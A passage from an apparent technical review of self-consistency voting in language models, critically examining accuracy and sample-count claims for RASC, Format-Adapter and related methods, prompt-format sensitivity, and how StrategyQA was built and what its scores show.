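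### Three prompts and a hundred questions

Wan and colleagues ran the prompt test with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 random questions from GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of samples.

| Method | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 69%, 40 | 75%, 40 | 85%, 40 |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 67%, 9.3 | 75%, 9.5 | 85%, 8.8 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 69%, 8.8 | 74%, 8.4 | 85%, 7.0 |
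| RASC | 69%, 5.1 | 75%, 5.3 | 85%, 5.0 |

Wan and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that RASC "consistently outperforms other methods across all prompting strategies", with higher accuracy and fewer samples. RASC uses the fewest samples under each prompt, but seven of its nine accuracy comparisons with the other three methods are ties, including all three with the full vote. In the remaining two, it leads Early-Stopping Self-Consistency by two questions and Adaptive-Consistency by one.

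RASC is meant to save samples, so matching the full vote's accuracy is a good result, but a tie on 100 questions is weak evidence. Each accuracy has a standard error of around four points. In a paired comparison, if RASC and the full vote each answered five questions correctly that the other got wrong, RASC's true accuracy could still be about six points lower.

The table also has no row for a single sampled answer, although Wan and colleagues include one in their main evaluation. Without it, readers can't calculate the accuracy gain under any of the three prompts. If single answers had scored 60%, 70% and 84%, for example, RASC's gain would be nine points with the zero-shot prompt, five with the few-shot prompt and one with the least-to-most prompt, and the table would look the same. Differences like these are plausible, given how much PaLM's gain changed when Wang and colleagues removed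 the worked examples.

The prompt has the largest effect in the table. The full vote is correct on 16 more questions with the least-to-most prompt than with the zero-shot prompt, which is too many to attribute to chance. Five samples with the least-to-most prompt also beat 40 with the zero-shot prompt by the same margin.

It's less clear what made that prompt better. The prompts differ in their worked examples, and only the zero-shot prompt tells the model to be as detailed as possible and to follow formatting instructions. If some answers broke the required format, parsing errors may have contributed to the gap. Zhou and colleagues changed only the decomposition and found a difference of about 1.5 points on GSM8K with an older model.

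Results differed far more between the two research groups than among the five sets of examples that Li and colleagues tried. Both groups tested a 40-sample vote on GSM8K with few-shot prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues measured 85.69% accuracy, and Wan and colleagues measured 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 83%. With the same window of five, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency drew 14.65 samples in Li and colleagues' test and 9.5 in Wan and colleagues' test. The prompts had different examples, and the groups may have used different versions of the model.

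### The effect of a five-answer buffer

A buffer of five answers takes at least five samples to fill, so the averages of 5.1, 5.3 and 5.0 are at or near the minimum.

With 100 questions, RASC had to accept 500 answers under each prompt. Where it averaged 5.1 samples per question, it drew about 510 answers and rejected about ten. It rejected about 30 under the few-shot prompt and fewer than five under the least-to-most prompt. The scorer accepted about 97% of the answers overall, so on almost every question RASC was a weighted vote over the first five samples.

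The low counts show that the scorer did not reject many answers under an unfamiliar prompt, since that would have raised the average. But a scorer that accepts nearly everything has little influence on when sampling stops, so the test can't show whether scoring the reasoning is useful under different prompts. Adaptive-Consistency can stop after four samples but usually needed more, so the prompt could affect its average more. That average fell from 8.8 samples with the zero-shot prompt to 7.0 with the least-to-most prompt, presumably because the answers agreed sooner.

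Wan and colleagues would have needed a plain vote over five samples as a baseline to separate the scorer's contribution from the effect of taking five samples. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this baseline could easily have tied with the full vote too, or come within a few questions of it. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured 83.31% for a plain vote over about seven samples and 85.69% for 40, a difference of two or three questions in a hundred.

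Aggarwal and colleagues made this kind of matched-budget comparison for Adaptive-Consistency. With an average of ten samples per question on GSM8K, their method was about three percentage points more accurate than a plain majority vote with the same budget. A comparison with 40 samples can't show this benefit.

RASC's sample counts also appear to conflict with the buffer size of five that Wan and colleagues report. In the main evaluation with GPT-4, RASC averaged 4.59 samples on maths, 4.74 on commonsense questions and 4.19 on symbolic tasks such as joining letters. On the elementary maths questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the average was 3.12. If every question needed five accepted answers, all these averages would be at least five. A smaller buffer would explain them, but Wan and colleagues mention no exception for these experiments. If the buffer was also smaller in the prompt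 test, the scorer rejected more answers there than the calculation above suggests.

They also give the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, as 0.5 in the main text and 0.7 in the appendix. A higher temperature usually makes answers vary more, so anyone reproducing the sample counts would need to know which value was used.

### The test on unseen questions

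The test on unseen data is much larger. Wan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,824 questions, 2,780 from StrategyQA and the rest from BIG-bench. RASC answered 58.1% of the questions correctly with an average of 5.8 samples per question, while self-consistency answered 57.9% correctly with 40. Wan and colleagues write that RASC outperformed self-consistency in accuracy while using 14.5% of the samples.

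The lead of 0.2 points is about 22 questions. Suppose that exactly one of the two methods is correct on *d* questions, and that on each of these either method is equally likely to be the correct one. Chance alone would then give the lead a standard deviation of √*d* questions. A lead of 22 is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × √*d*, which requires *d* to be below about 126, or 1.2% of the questions. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true lead could be anywhere from 11 to 32 questions, and the limit on *d* from about 0.3% to 2.5% of the questions.

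Wan and colleagues don't report how often the methods disagreed. Li and colleagues found that Early-Stopping Self-Consistency returned the same answer as the full vote on 99.25% of StrategyQA questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that method stops early only when five answers in a row agree, whereas RASC can stop with its five accepted answers split three to two.

When the model's answers to a yes/no question are split 0.6 to 0.4, a vote over five samples and a vote over 40 give different answers about three times in ten. If one question in 30 were like this, the two votes would differ on about 1% of the benchmark. The lead of 22 questions is therefore probably due to chance.

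The same numbers support a more modest claim much better, that RASC is about as accurate as the full vote on this set. Even if the two methods differed in correctness on 10% of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. The prompt test is far less precise because it has only 100 questions.

This result is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a single answer would have been, and Wan and colleagues' test again has no such baseline. On StrategyQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Li and colleagues found that voting raised accuracy from 67.66% for one greedy answer to 75.90% for the full vote. If voting helped as much in Wan and colleagues' test, RASC preserved a worthwhile gain. But if voting corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, so that a single answer also scored about 58%, there was no gain to preserve, and almost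 any stopping rule would have matched the full vote.

The combined accuracy could also hide a loss on one of the two sources. If RASC had lost two points on StrategyQA and gained one point on the BIG-bench questions, the overall result would have been almost identical. Wan and colleagues describe all 10,824 questions as requiring implicit reasoning steps. StrategyQA's questions do by design, but BIG-bench also covers subjects such as linguistics, mathematics and social bias.

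They also don't list the BIG-bench tasks that supplied the other 8,044 questions. StrategyQA is itself a BIG-bench task, and Wang and colleagues took their StrategyQA questions from BIG-bench. Without a list, readers can't tell whether some questions were counted twice.

The sample count is more informative here than in the prompt test. If the buffer held five answers, an average of 5.8 samples means that the scorer accepted about 86% of the samples. The votes were right 58% of the time, and a single answer was probably right no more often than that. If so, at least about a third of the accepted answers were wrong, even though the scorer had given each one at least a 50% chance of being right.

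One feature may contribute to this on yes/no questions. Once the model has answered both "yes" and "no", every later answer matches an earlier one, so the feature with the strongest correlation no longer distinguishes between answers. (In their appendix, Wan and colleagues describe the feature differently, as a match with the most common earlier answer, which would avoid the problem.)

Wan and colleagues did not test the three prompting styles on the unseen datasets. A scorer might work when only the prompting style or only the dataset changes, but fail when both change.

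### "No significant difference" and "accuracy maintained"

Wan and colleagues conclude that RASC saves samples "while maintaining accuracy", and support this with significance tests on the datasets in their main evaluation. The table shows, in percentage points, their results and the gain from voting compared with using one chain of thought. That gain varied among the four models they tested.

| Questions | RASC minus full vote | 95% interval | Gain from the full vote |
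|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.7 | −4.1 to +2.8 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Commonsense | −0.8 | −5.7 to +4.1 | 4.8 to 5.8 |
| Symbolic | +0.7 | −7.1 to +8.4 | 4.7 to 5.8 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that accuracy was maintained. A significance test assumes the methods are equally accurate and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With fewer test questions, the data are less likely to contradict it, even if the methods do differ in accuracy.

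The intervals are more useful because they show which true differences fit the data. On maths, RASC could be anywhere from 4.1 points worse than the full vote to 2.8 points better. A loss of 4.1 points would remove roughly three quarters of the gain that most of the models get from voting. On commonsense and symbolic questions, the intervals include losses about as large as the whole gain, or larger. The tests can't rule out that RASC loses most of the gain from voting, although nothing in them suggests that it does.

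To support a claim of "accuracy maintained", researchers need to set a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest loss they would regard as unimportant. They can then claim success if the interval excludes losses that large or larger. With a one-point margin, RASC would fail on all three kinds of question. With a five-point margin, it would pass on maths, but in a large enough test, so would a method that lost nearly all the gain from voting.

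A paired analysis of the same data might have supported a stronger conclusion. The interval for maths is about as wide as one would get by treating the two methods' results as separate samples of 1,600 answers each. If the methods differed in correctness on 5% of 1,600 questions, a paired interval would run from about −1.8 to +0.4 points. That would rule out a loss of half the gain, which the published interval can't do.

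At least one line in the published tests also looks like a copying error. The commonsense results for RASC against the full vote match those for RASC against Adaptive-Consistency to the last decimal place, even though the two baselines have different commonsense accuracies with three of the four models in the main evaluation.

That evaluation has 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of question, and RASC equalled or beat the full vote in ten of them. It did worse only with Vicuna-13B, by 0.9 points on commonsense questions and 2.0 points on symbolic ones. On the symbolic questions, the full vote had gained 5.8 points over a single answer. The losses could be due to chance, but Early-Stopping Self-Consistency also lost noticeable accuracy with Vicuna-13B and with no other model in the evaluation. Averaging over models would make a problem limited to one model hard to see.

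The evidence that RASC saves samples compared with drawing 40 is far stronger. On average, it drew 32.5 fewer per question on maths, 34.8 fewer on commonsense questions and 32.4 fewer on symbolic ones, and the widest of the three 95% intervals extends only about half a sample in each direction. The saving was just as large under all three prompts and on the unseen questions, and uncertainty about the buffer size doesn't affect it. Compared with Adaptive-Consistency, which already stops early, RASC drew between three and eight fewer samples per question. A plain vote over seven samples would use 33 fewer than 40 on every question without a scorer, but Wan and colleagues did not test its accuracy.

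## Experiments that vary the prompt and the number of samples together

Liu and colleagues varied the prompt and the number of samples together, using six models from 2024, eight prompting strategies and six benchmarks. Most robustness checks vary only one of the two, so they can't show whether the best prompt for a single answer is also the best for a vote over 40 answers.

### Eight prompting strategies

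Liu and colleagues took a majority vote over the sampled answers for five of the strategies. Three of these are zero-shot chain of thought, least-to-most prompting and direct prompting, which gives the model only the question. The other two are step-back prompting, which asks for the relevant principles first (prompt A in the earlier GSM8K example), and analogical prompting, which asks the model to recall and solve a similar problem first.

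The remaining strategies are iterative. The model revises its own answer over several rounds, debates with copies of itself, or writes several solutions and picks the most promising. Liu and colleagues did not run these with very large budgets, because the prompts become long and expensive, so their results for large numbers of votes cover only the other five.

They repeated every measurement five times and averaged the accuracies. They compared the strategies at equal numbers of samples and at equal cost. To calculate cost, they priced each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes at four times the price of a token it reads, as the commercial providers did.

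With few samples, a more elaborate prompt sometimes had the highest average accuracy. With many samples, chain of thought did best on all six models, whether the prompts were compared at equal numbers of samples or at equal cost.

Results on individual benchmarks are less regular. According to Liu and colleagues, about 80% of the results for single models and benchmarks follow the pattern, which would be 29 of the 36 pairs. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, for example, least-to-most prompting was best for a single answer, chain of thought for three, five and ten votes, and step-back prompting from 20 votes up to 1,000. Someone running a robustness check with ten samples would therefore choose a different prompt than someone using 40.

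A pilot run can predict such reversals. Liu and colleagues used 40 answers per question to estimate the probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer, then calculated the vote's accuracy at other sample sizes. In the Llama-3-8B example, this identified the best prompt at all eleven sizes they tried. The calculation requires the correct answers, so researchers can use it to choose a prompt for a labelled benchmark but not for new questions.

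### Whether the differences matter

Liu and colleagues also estimated the accuracy that each prompt would reach with unlimited votes.

| Model | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.1% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.4% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
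| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Chain of thought beats least-to-most by 0.1 to 1.0 points. The benchmarks have 3,800 questions in total, so if each counts equally, the 0.6-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B is about 23 questions. That lead would be statistically significant only if one prompt was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 138 questions, and Liu and colleagues don't report that count. With GPT-4o-mini, both prompts make the correct answer the most likely one on 89.8% of the questions, so the 0.1-point lead is about the size of a rounding error.

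Chain of thought is ahead on all six models, which suggests the advantage is real, although the models answered the same questions and so are not six independent tests. But the advantage is too small to matter for most purposes. The more useful finding is that decomposing the question brings no lasting benefit once there are many votes, so there is little reason to use the longer prompt.

Other choices of prompt do matter. Analogical prompting has an estimated limit of 81.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and 81.9% with GPT-4o-mini, seven and eight points below chain of thought. Its wrong answers are also much more concentrated than those from the other prompts. On a measure where zero means all wrong answers are equally common, it scores between 0.11 and 0.20, while the other four prompts score below 0.10 on every model. Liu and colleagues' explanation that elaborate instructions push a model towards the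 same mistakes fits analogical prompting well, but the differences among the other prompts are small.

The experiment covers only two of the three classic styles. Its chain-of-thought prompt never includes a worked example, so it doesn't test few-shot chain of thought. The least-to-most prompt includes no worked examples except on GSM8K and GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers), where it has one. On those two benchmarks, a difference between the prompts could come from the decomposition, the example, or both.

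The six benchmarks are three sets of maths problems and three MMLU sets on high-school biology, chemistry and physics. Liu and colleagues later added GPQA and the 2024 AIME problems, but tested only Qwen2.5-7B on them. Chain of thought did best on GPQA with many votes, and direct prompting did best on AIME. None of these benchmarks contains implicit yes/no questions like the one about Aristotle's laptop, so the experiment can't show which prompt would do best on them.

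The overall averages also hide differences between questions. On GPQA, a single answer from Qwen2.5-7B would be correct 65.4% of the time if the best prompt were chosen for each question, whereas a vote over 100 answers under one prompt is correct just over 30% of the time. This gap suggests that different prompts fail on different questions, although picking the best of several noisy estimates also inflates it. Choosing prompts that well requires knowing the correct answers. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen choose the prompt itself on GSM8K, it picked chain of thought for 99.7% of the questions.

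### Changes of format that keep the meaning

The prompts in that experiment ask the model to do different things, but much smaller changes can also affect accuracy, such as replacing a colon with a dash or labelling the options 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that open models of the time could be highly sensitive to such changes in few-shot prompts, and argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model. They also cite Armen Aghajanyan, who saw MMLU accuracy rise by 6 to 10 points when the option labels changed from A to (A).

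Some effects on older models were even larger. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a 2024 test of Llama-2-70B-chat in which the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

*Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) altered GSM8K questions and compared the three classic styles on them, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models. Replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms generally lowered accuracy more than adding typos or a repeated sentence did. Zero-shot prompting was more robust than the styles with worked examples when those examples were clean, but adding similar noise to the examples mostly helped. The researchers left least-to-most out of their StrategyQA test because the dataset lacks high-quality sub-questions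 to use as examples.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for reducing sensitivity to prompt format. They tested eight open models with up to nine billion parameters on 52 multiple-choice or classification tasks. For each task they measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples.

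Batch calibration worked best under these conditions. It calculates how strongly the model favours each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that preference. It significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. Averaging the model's answer probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread on only one model.

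When Seleznyov and colleagues resampled each task so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, batch calibration fell from above the two-example baseline to below it in average rank. The method implicitly assumes that the answers are about equally common. Fine-tuning on data from another source lowered accuracy below the baseline. A method that makes a model robust to new formats can therefore still fail on a new dataset.

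Larger models were much less sensitive. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On some tasks, the two larger models still had spreads of eight to ten points.

For those two models, Seleznyov and colleagues also took a majority vote over answers from different formats. Poor performance in one format doesn't change the result of a vote if most of the other formats agree. Voting reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged. They compared the vote with a single answer in one format, so the experiment does not separate the effect of mixing formats from the effect of voting.

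These tasks did not require a chain of thought, so the spreads may not carry over to long reasoning. They could be larger there, since all the open models were more sensitive to format when they had to write out an answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the given options. With Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for option probabilities. The scoring required an exact match with the correct answer, so some of this gap may come from answers in an unexpected form rather than worse choices.

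The prompt can also affect how much error is left for voting to correct. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that the better ones also gave less variable results. This link may be partly arithmetic, since an accuracy close to 100% has little room to vary.

### Voting across formats

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes self-consistency as a partial remedy for prompt sensitivity. In *FORMAT-ADAPTER*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why it can only be partial. In their account, each answer combines what the model tends to say under a given format with random variation. Voting under one format removes the random variation but keeps any error the format causes.

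In one example, the model had to find the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. In the usual format, it counted only the cases where both primes are odd and answered 25/36. When it had to use set notation, it listed 2 separately as the only even prime, added the case where both people choose it, and reached the correct answer of 26/36.

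Mixing formats can help even if no single format is good. Suppose one format gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and a second format has the same probabilities but a different wrong answer. With many votes, either format alone almost always gives a wrong result. If half of the votes come from each format, the correct answer still has probability 0.4, but each of the two wrong answers has only about 0.25, so the correct answer wins. Mixing can also make results worse. If one format is right on a yes/no question with probability 0.6 and another with 0.3, an equal mixture is right with probability 0.45, so voting favours the wrong answer.

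Wang, Zhang and colleagues' derivation doesn't allow for this second case. It starts from a formula in which the error of a vote equals the average error of the individual answers minus their average disagreement with the winning answer. If two answers out of three are right, the formula correctly gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. But if two answers agree on the same wrong result and the third is right, the average error is 2/3 and the disagreement is 1/3, so the formula gives an error of 1/3 when the vote is wrong and its error should be 1. For a wrong vote on a yes/no question, the formula would have to add the disagreement instead of subtracting it.

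The proof also wrongly assumes that the randomness in each answer disappears as more answers are sampled. The hundredth answer is as random as the first, and only the effect of this randomness on the vote shrinks. The basic argument holds without the proof, because many votes under one format do settle on that format's most likely answer. But the claim that mixing formats improves accuracy needs support from experiments.

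Format-Adapter, the resulting method, has the model propose formats for a task, such as other languages, notations or levels of explanation. The model answers the question in each format and rates every answer from 1 to 10. The method then keeps the set of answers with the lowest error, as estimated by the formula above, and takes a vote among them. Across random sets of formats on MATH, the estimated error had a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy, which gives the estimate some support.

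The table shows how many percentage points Format-Adapter gained over an ordinary vote with the same number of answers. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

| Model | GSM8K, 256 hard questions | ARC-Challenge, 256 hard questions | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 | 39.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
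| gpt-5-nano | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The gains are positive everywhere, but the two largest come from questions that the researchers selected because they were "not well solved by the current LLMs". Such selection can favour a new format. Suppose two formats each solve 80% of all questions, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the questions that the first format failed, the second will solve 80% of them and look far better, even though the formats are equally good.

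Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't name the models they used to select the hard questions, but the results suggest they were similar to Llama-3.1-8B. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B gets 23.0% of the hard GSM8K questions and 16.8% of the hard ARC questions right, while Qwen3-8B gets 78.3% and 83.2%. In an ordinary vote on the ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer every time. The gains on MATH-500 and GPQA are a better guide because those benchmarks don't have this selection problem.

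Some of the smaller leads also disappear when the experiments are repeated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that Format-Adapter beats the strongest competing method by an average of 2.2% in relative terms. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, their main table has 60.4% for Format-Adapter and 59.2% for the strongest competitor, Forest-of-Thought, which combines several search trees. But over five runs with different random seeds, Format-Adapter averaged 56.7%. On GPQA, its five-run average was 33.2%, slightly below the competitor's 33.6%. Both averages are still higher than those of an ordinary vote, which were 51.4% on MATH-500 and 30.8% on GPQA.

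A simpler comparison in their appendix tests the argument about formats more directly. Voting over all the proposed formats, without selecting among them, gave Llama-3.1-8B 54.0% on MATH-500 and 33.9% on GPQA. Varying the format alone therefore accounts for much of the gain on both benchmarks, and selecting formats adds little or nothing on GPQA.

Format-Adapter and the ordinary vote also used different amounts of computation, even though they generated the same number of answers. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, Format-Adapter generated 19,297 tokens per question, 39% more than the ordinary vote. A fair test would give the ordinary vote the same number of tokens, though Llama-3.1-8B's repeated answers suggest that extra votes would have helped little on some questions.

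### Agreement between a written solution and a program

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* uses just two formats, an ordinary chain of thought and a short program that computes the answer. The model alternates between them and stops sampling when their answers agree. For the question about Henry, the chain of thought might place the second stop at mile 45 and subtract 20, while the program computes 60 − 20 − 15. Both give 25, so sampling stops after two answers.

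The reason for this rule is that written solutions and programs tend to go wrong in different ways. A written solution may contain an arithmetic error, which a program avoids, while a program may express a relationship incorrectly. Two written solutions are more likely to contain the same mistake.

The researchers tested five models on 500 questions from each of five maths and finance benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

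| Method | Accuracy | Answers drawn |
|---|---|---|
| One written solution | 81.4% | 1 |
| Vote over written solutions | 84.6% | 40 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, written solutions | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Stop when any written solution and program agree | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Stop early only if the first solution and first program agree | 85.6% | 6.3 |
| Best vote over both forms | 85.7% | 40 |

The last two stopping rules also include Adaptive-Consistency's test, in case one answer becomes dominant without the two forms agreeing. On average, 78.6% of the questions needed only two answers.

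Adaptive-Consistency applied to a mixture of written solutions and programs was about as accurate as the new rules but needed 8.2 answers. The higher accuracy therefore seems to come from mixing the two forms, and the savings from stopping when they agree. Stopping when the first two written solutions agreed gave lower accuracy and saved fewer samples.

Agreement between the two forms does not guarantee a correct answer. The researchers call an answer "safe" if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. When the two forms agreed, more than 99% of answers were safe. When both forms failed together, they had usually misread the problem in the same way, such as by treating a recurring salary increase as a single one. More sampling rarely corrects such mistakes.

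The rule is also less reliable with a weak model. After the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to write better programs, stopping at any agreement scored 49.8% on MATH, while the full vote scored 51.4%. Preliminary results on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, were also positive, but the main experiments all use problems whose answers a program can calculate. For the question about Aristotle's laptop, a program would mostly restate facts the model had already recalled, so it might repeat the same mistakes.

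### Models trained to reason at length

Nearly all the models discussed so far answer with a short chain of thought or none. Newer models learn during training to write long reasoning before they answer, which makes an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" largely redundant. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, was part of the experiment with programs. Forty votes raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, while GPT-3.5 gained 7.2 points from the same number. R1's first solution and first program also agreed more often than those of weaker models. The prompts for both R1 and GPT-3.5 included worked examples, so the results don't show what would have happened without them.

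Worked examples can make a reasoning model less accurate. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests everyday reasoning under altered rules, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly with a zero-shot prompt. With a few-shot prompt, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Some ordinary models lost more, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. Because R1's zero-shot score was already perfect, the test could not show any benefit from giving it examples.

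Small changes of wording seem to affect length more than accuracy. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested Qwen3 14B with two zero-shot prompts. One gave 99.4% accuracy using 4,931 tokens, and the other gave 99.2% using 4,246, or 14% fewer. The paper's own method first extracts the important facts from the question, and it used 2,437 tokens with one wording and 3,184 with another. Accuracy was so close to 100% that these questions can't show whether wording affects accuracy on harder ones.

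*ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference between two prompts for three reasoning models, but it measured how well the models followed instructions while reasoning, not whether their answers were right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the share of GPT-5.2's reasoning chains judged to contain an error fell from 23% to about 19% with a prompt urging caution. That difference could easily be chance, since there were only 50 scenarios per prompt.

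The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompting can still matter for reasoning models, and the evidence from *Absurd World* favours leaving the examples out. The case for least-to-most prompting is weaker than it was in 2022, since even the non-reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' experiment got no lasting gain from it. None of these tests tried least-to-most on a reasoning model, or varied the three prompting styles and the number of votes together on one, so the size of the voting gain under each style remains unmeasured for reasoning models.

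## Implicit reasoning questions and evidence from many kinds of task

Most of the experiments described so far use maths problems or exam questions. To test a method on something different, researchers often use StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Its results need careful reading because random guessing would get about half the answers right.

### Where the questions came from

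To collect the questions for *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) gave each crowd worker the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "Silk", and an answer, yes or no. The worker wrote a question about the term that had this answer and listed the facts needed to reach it. Choosing the answers in advance kept yes and no roughly balanced. "Yes" is correct for 46.8% of the 2,290 training questions and 46.1% of the 490 test questions, so a program that always answers "no" scores 53% to 54%.

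The researchers then tried each question on several small language models. They rejected it if at least four of five fixed models answered correctly, or if three further models all did. They kept retraining these three on the questions collected so far, to catch patterns that the writers repeated. The filter removed 3,305 questions, more than the 2,780 in the finished dataset. In the questions that remained, the obvious association is probably wrong unusually often. If newer models have learned some of the same associations, their most likely answer will often be wrong too, and voting can't correct that.

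Another worker split each accepted question into steps, and three more looked for Wikipedia paragraphs to support them. Two of the researchers checked 100 questions and judged 81% to be both multi-step and implicit. The researchers also answered 100 questions with access to Wikipedia and got 87% right. Most of their errors came from trouble finding evidence, so a model that already has the facts could score higher.

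Some of the labels are doubtful, so a vote that settles on the true answer can be marked wrong. In a separate check of 100 questions, experts agreed with 94% of the answers and disagreed with 2%, and the rest were ambiguous or impossible to settle. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) describes a method in which code-davinci-002 writes several chains of thought with the help of web searches and then combines them into one explanation. Of 100 supposed errors on StrategyQA, 20 were acceptable answers to questions that were ambiguous, outdated or mislabelled. The method got 26.4% of the questions wrong, so this problem affects about 5% of the benchmark, which is similar to the 6% of answers that the experts did not agree with.

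The answers to the training questions have been public since 2021, so models trained later may have seen them. Because Geva and colleagues withhold the answers to the 490 test questions, some researchers test on part of the training set instead. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) is one example.

### A missing fact or a missed step

Another StrategyQA question is "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?" The dataset splits it into three steps: find the citizenship requirement for voting in New Mexico, find the one for being president of Mexico, and compare them. Voting requires US citizenship and the presidency requires Mexican citizenship, so the answer is no.

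A model that has learned the false claim that New Mexico lets non-citizens vote in primaries can take all three steps and still answer yes. Another model might have both facts right but leave citizenship out of its reasoning, and answer yes because the president is an adult. Extra samples are more likely to help the second model. Chains of thought vary in which considerations they include, so some will probably include citizenship, whereas a false fact tends to recur in every chain.

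The 100 errors from *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* include both kinds of failure. In 24, none of the chains contained the necessary steps. In eight, the search returned irrelevant text, and in 15 the chains contained contradictory statements. In the remaining categories, the model had a correct explanation available but wrote a wrong one (20), or wrote a correct explanation and then gave the wrong answer (17). A model without web search would presumably lack facts more often.

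The same experiments show that StrategyQA is a poor stand-in for implicit questions in general. They tested three implicit datasets with the same model and similar prompts. Voting over 15 chains instead of using one raised accuracy from 69.3% to 74.6% on StrategyQA, but only from 38.3% to 38.6% on Fermi, a set of estimation problems. Accuracy stayed at 78.3% on QuaRTz, which asks about qualitative relationships. On four datasets with explicit steps, the gains were between 1.0 and 3.9 points. So whether a question states its steps doesn't predict how much voting helps.

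### What a yes/no format hides

With five chains per question, at least one gave the right answer on 94.4% of the StrategyQA questions, while a vote over the five was right on 72.2%. Because the questions are yes-or-no, five coin tosses would include the right answer 96.9% of the time, so the 94.4% is almost no evidence of what the model knows. The corresponding figures for HotpotQA, where answers are names or short phrases, are 68.0% and 51.3%. This gap is better evidence that the model knows answers the vote misses, because a model rarely guesses a name by luck.

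Correct answers are also weaker evidence of correct reasoning on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 chains from LaMDA that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found that only one used incorrect reasoning, but it warns that reaching the right answer through incorrect reasoning is much more likely in these two formats.

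Kawabata and Sugawara measured how often correct answers came with valid reasoning on StrategyQA, using Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. The model's answers were correct in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4 rated the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. GPT-4's ratings matched the researchers' own only moderately well, so the 19% is approximate. It is still below the 31% expected if the model had reasoned soundly on 18% of the questions and guessed on the rest, which would also have given it a score of 59%.

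Stronger models make this mistake too, even when the answer isn't yes or no. *Cofca* (2024), a benchmark of multi-step questions about counterfactual facts, checked 20 correct answers from GPT-4 and found that about four rested on wrong answers to the intermediate questions.

A model given the right evidence may not use it. In *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (2022), a model trained on StrategyQA answered almost as well from irrelevant paragraphs as from the correct ones. A higher score on this benchmark may therefore reflect better guesses. A vote can also count several chains as agreeing when their reasons contradict each other.

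### When the voters share a false belief

If a model's training makes a false belief its most likely answer, most of its samples will repeat that belief.

The theoretical paper *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for voters that share some influence, such as their training data. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the probability that the shared influence leaves each voter right less than half of the time. Influences that never push voters below one half only slow the vote's convergence on the right answer, but those that do cause errors that more votes cannot remove.

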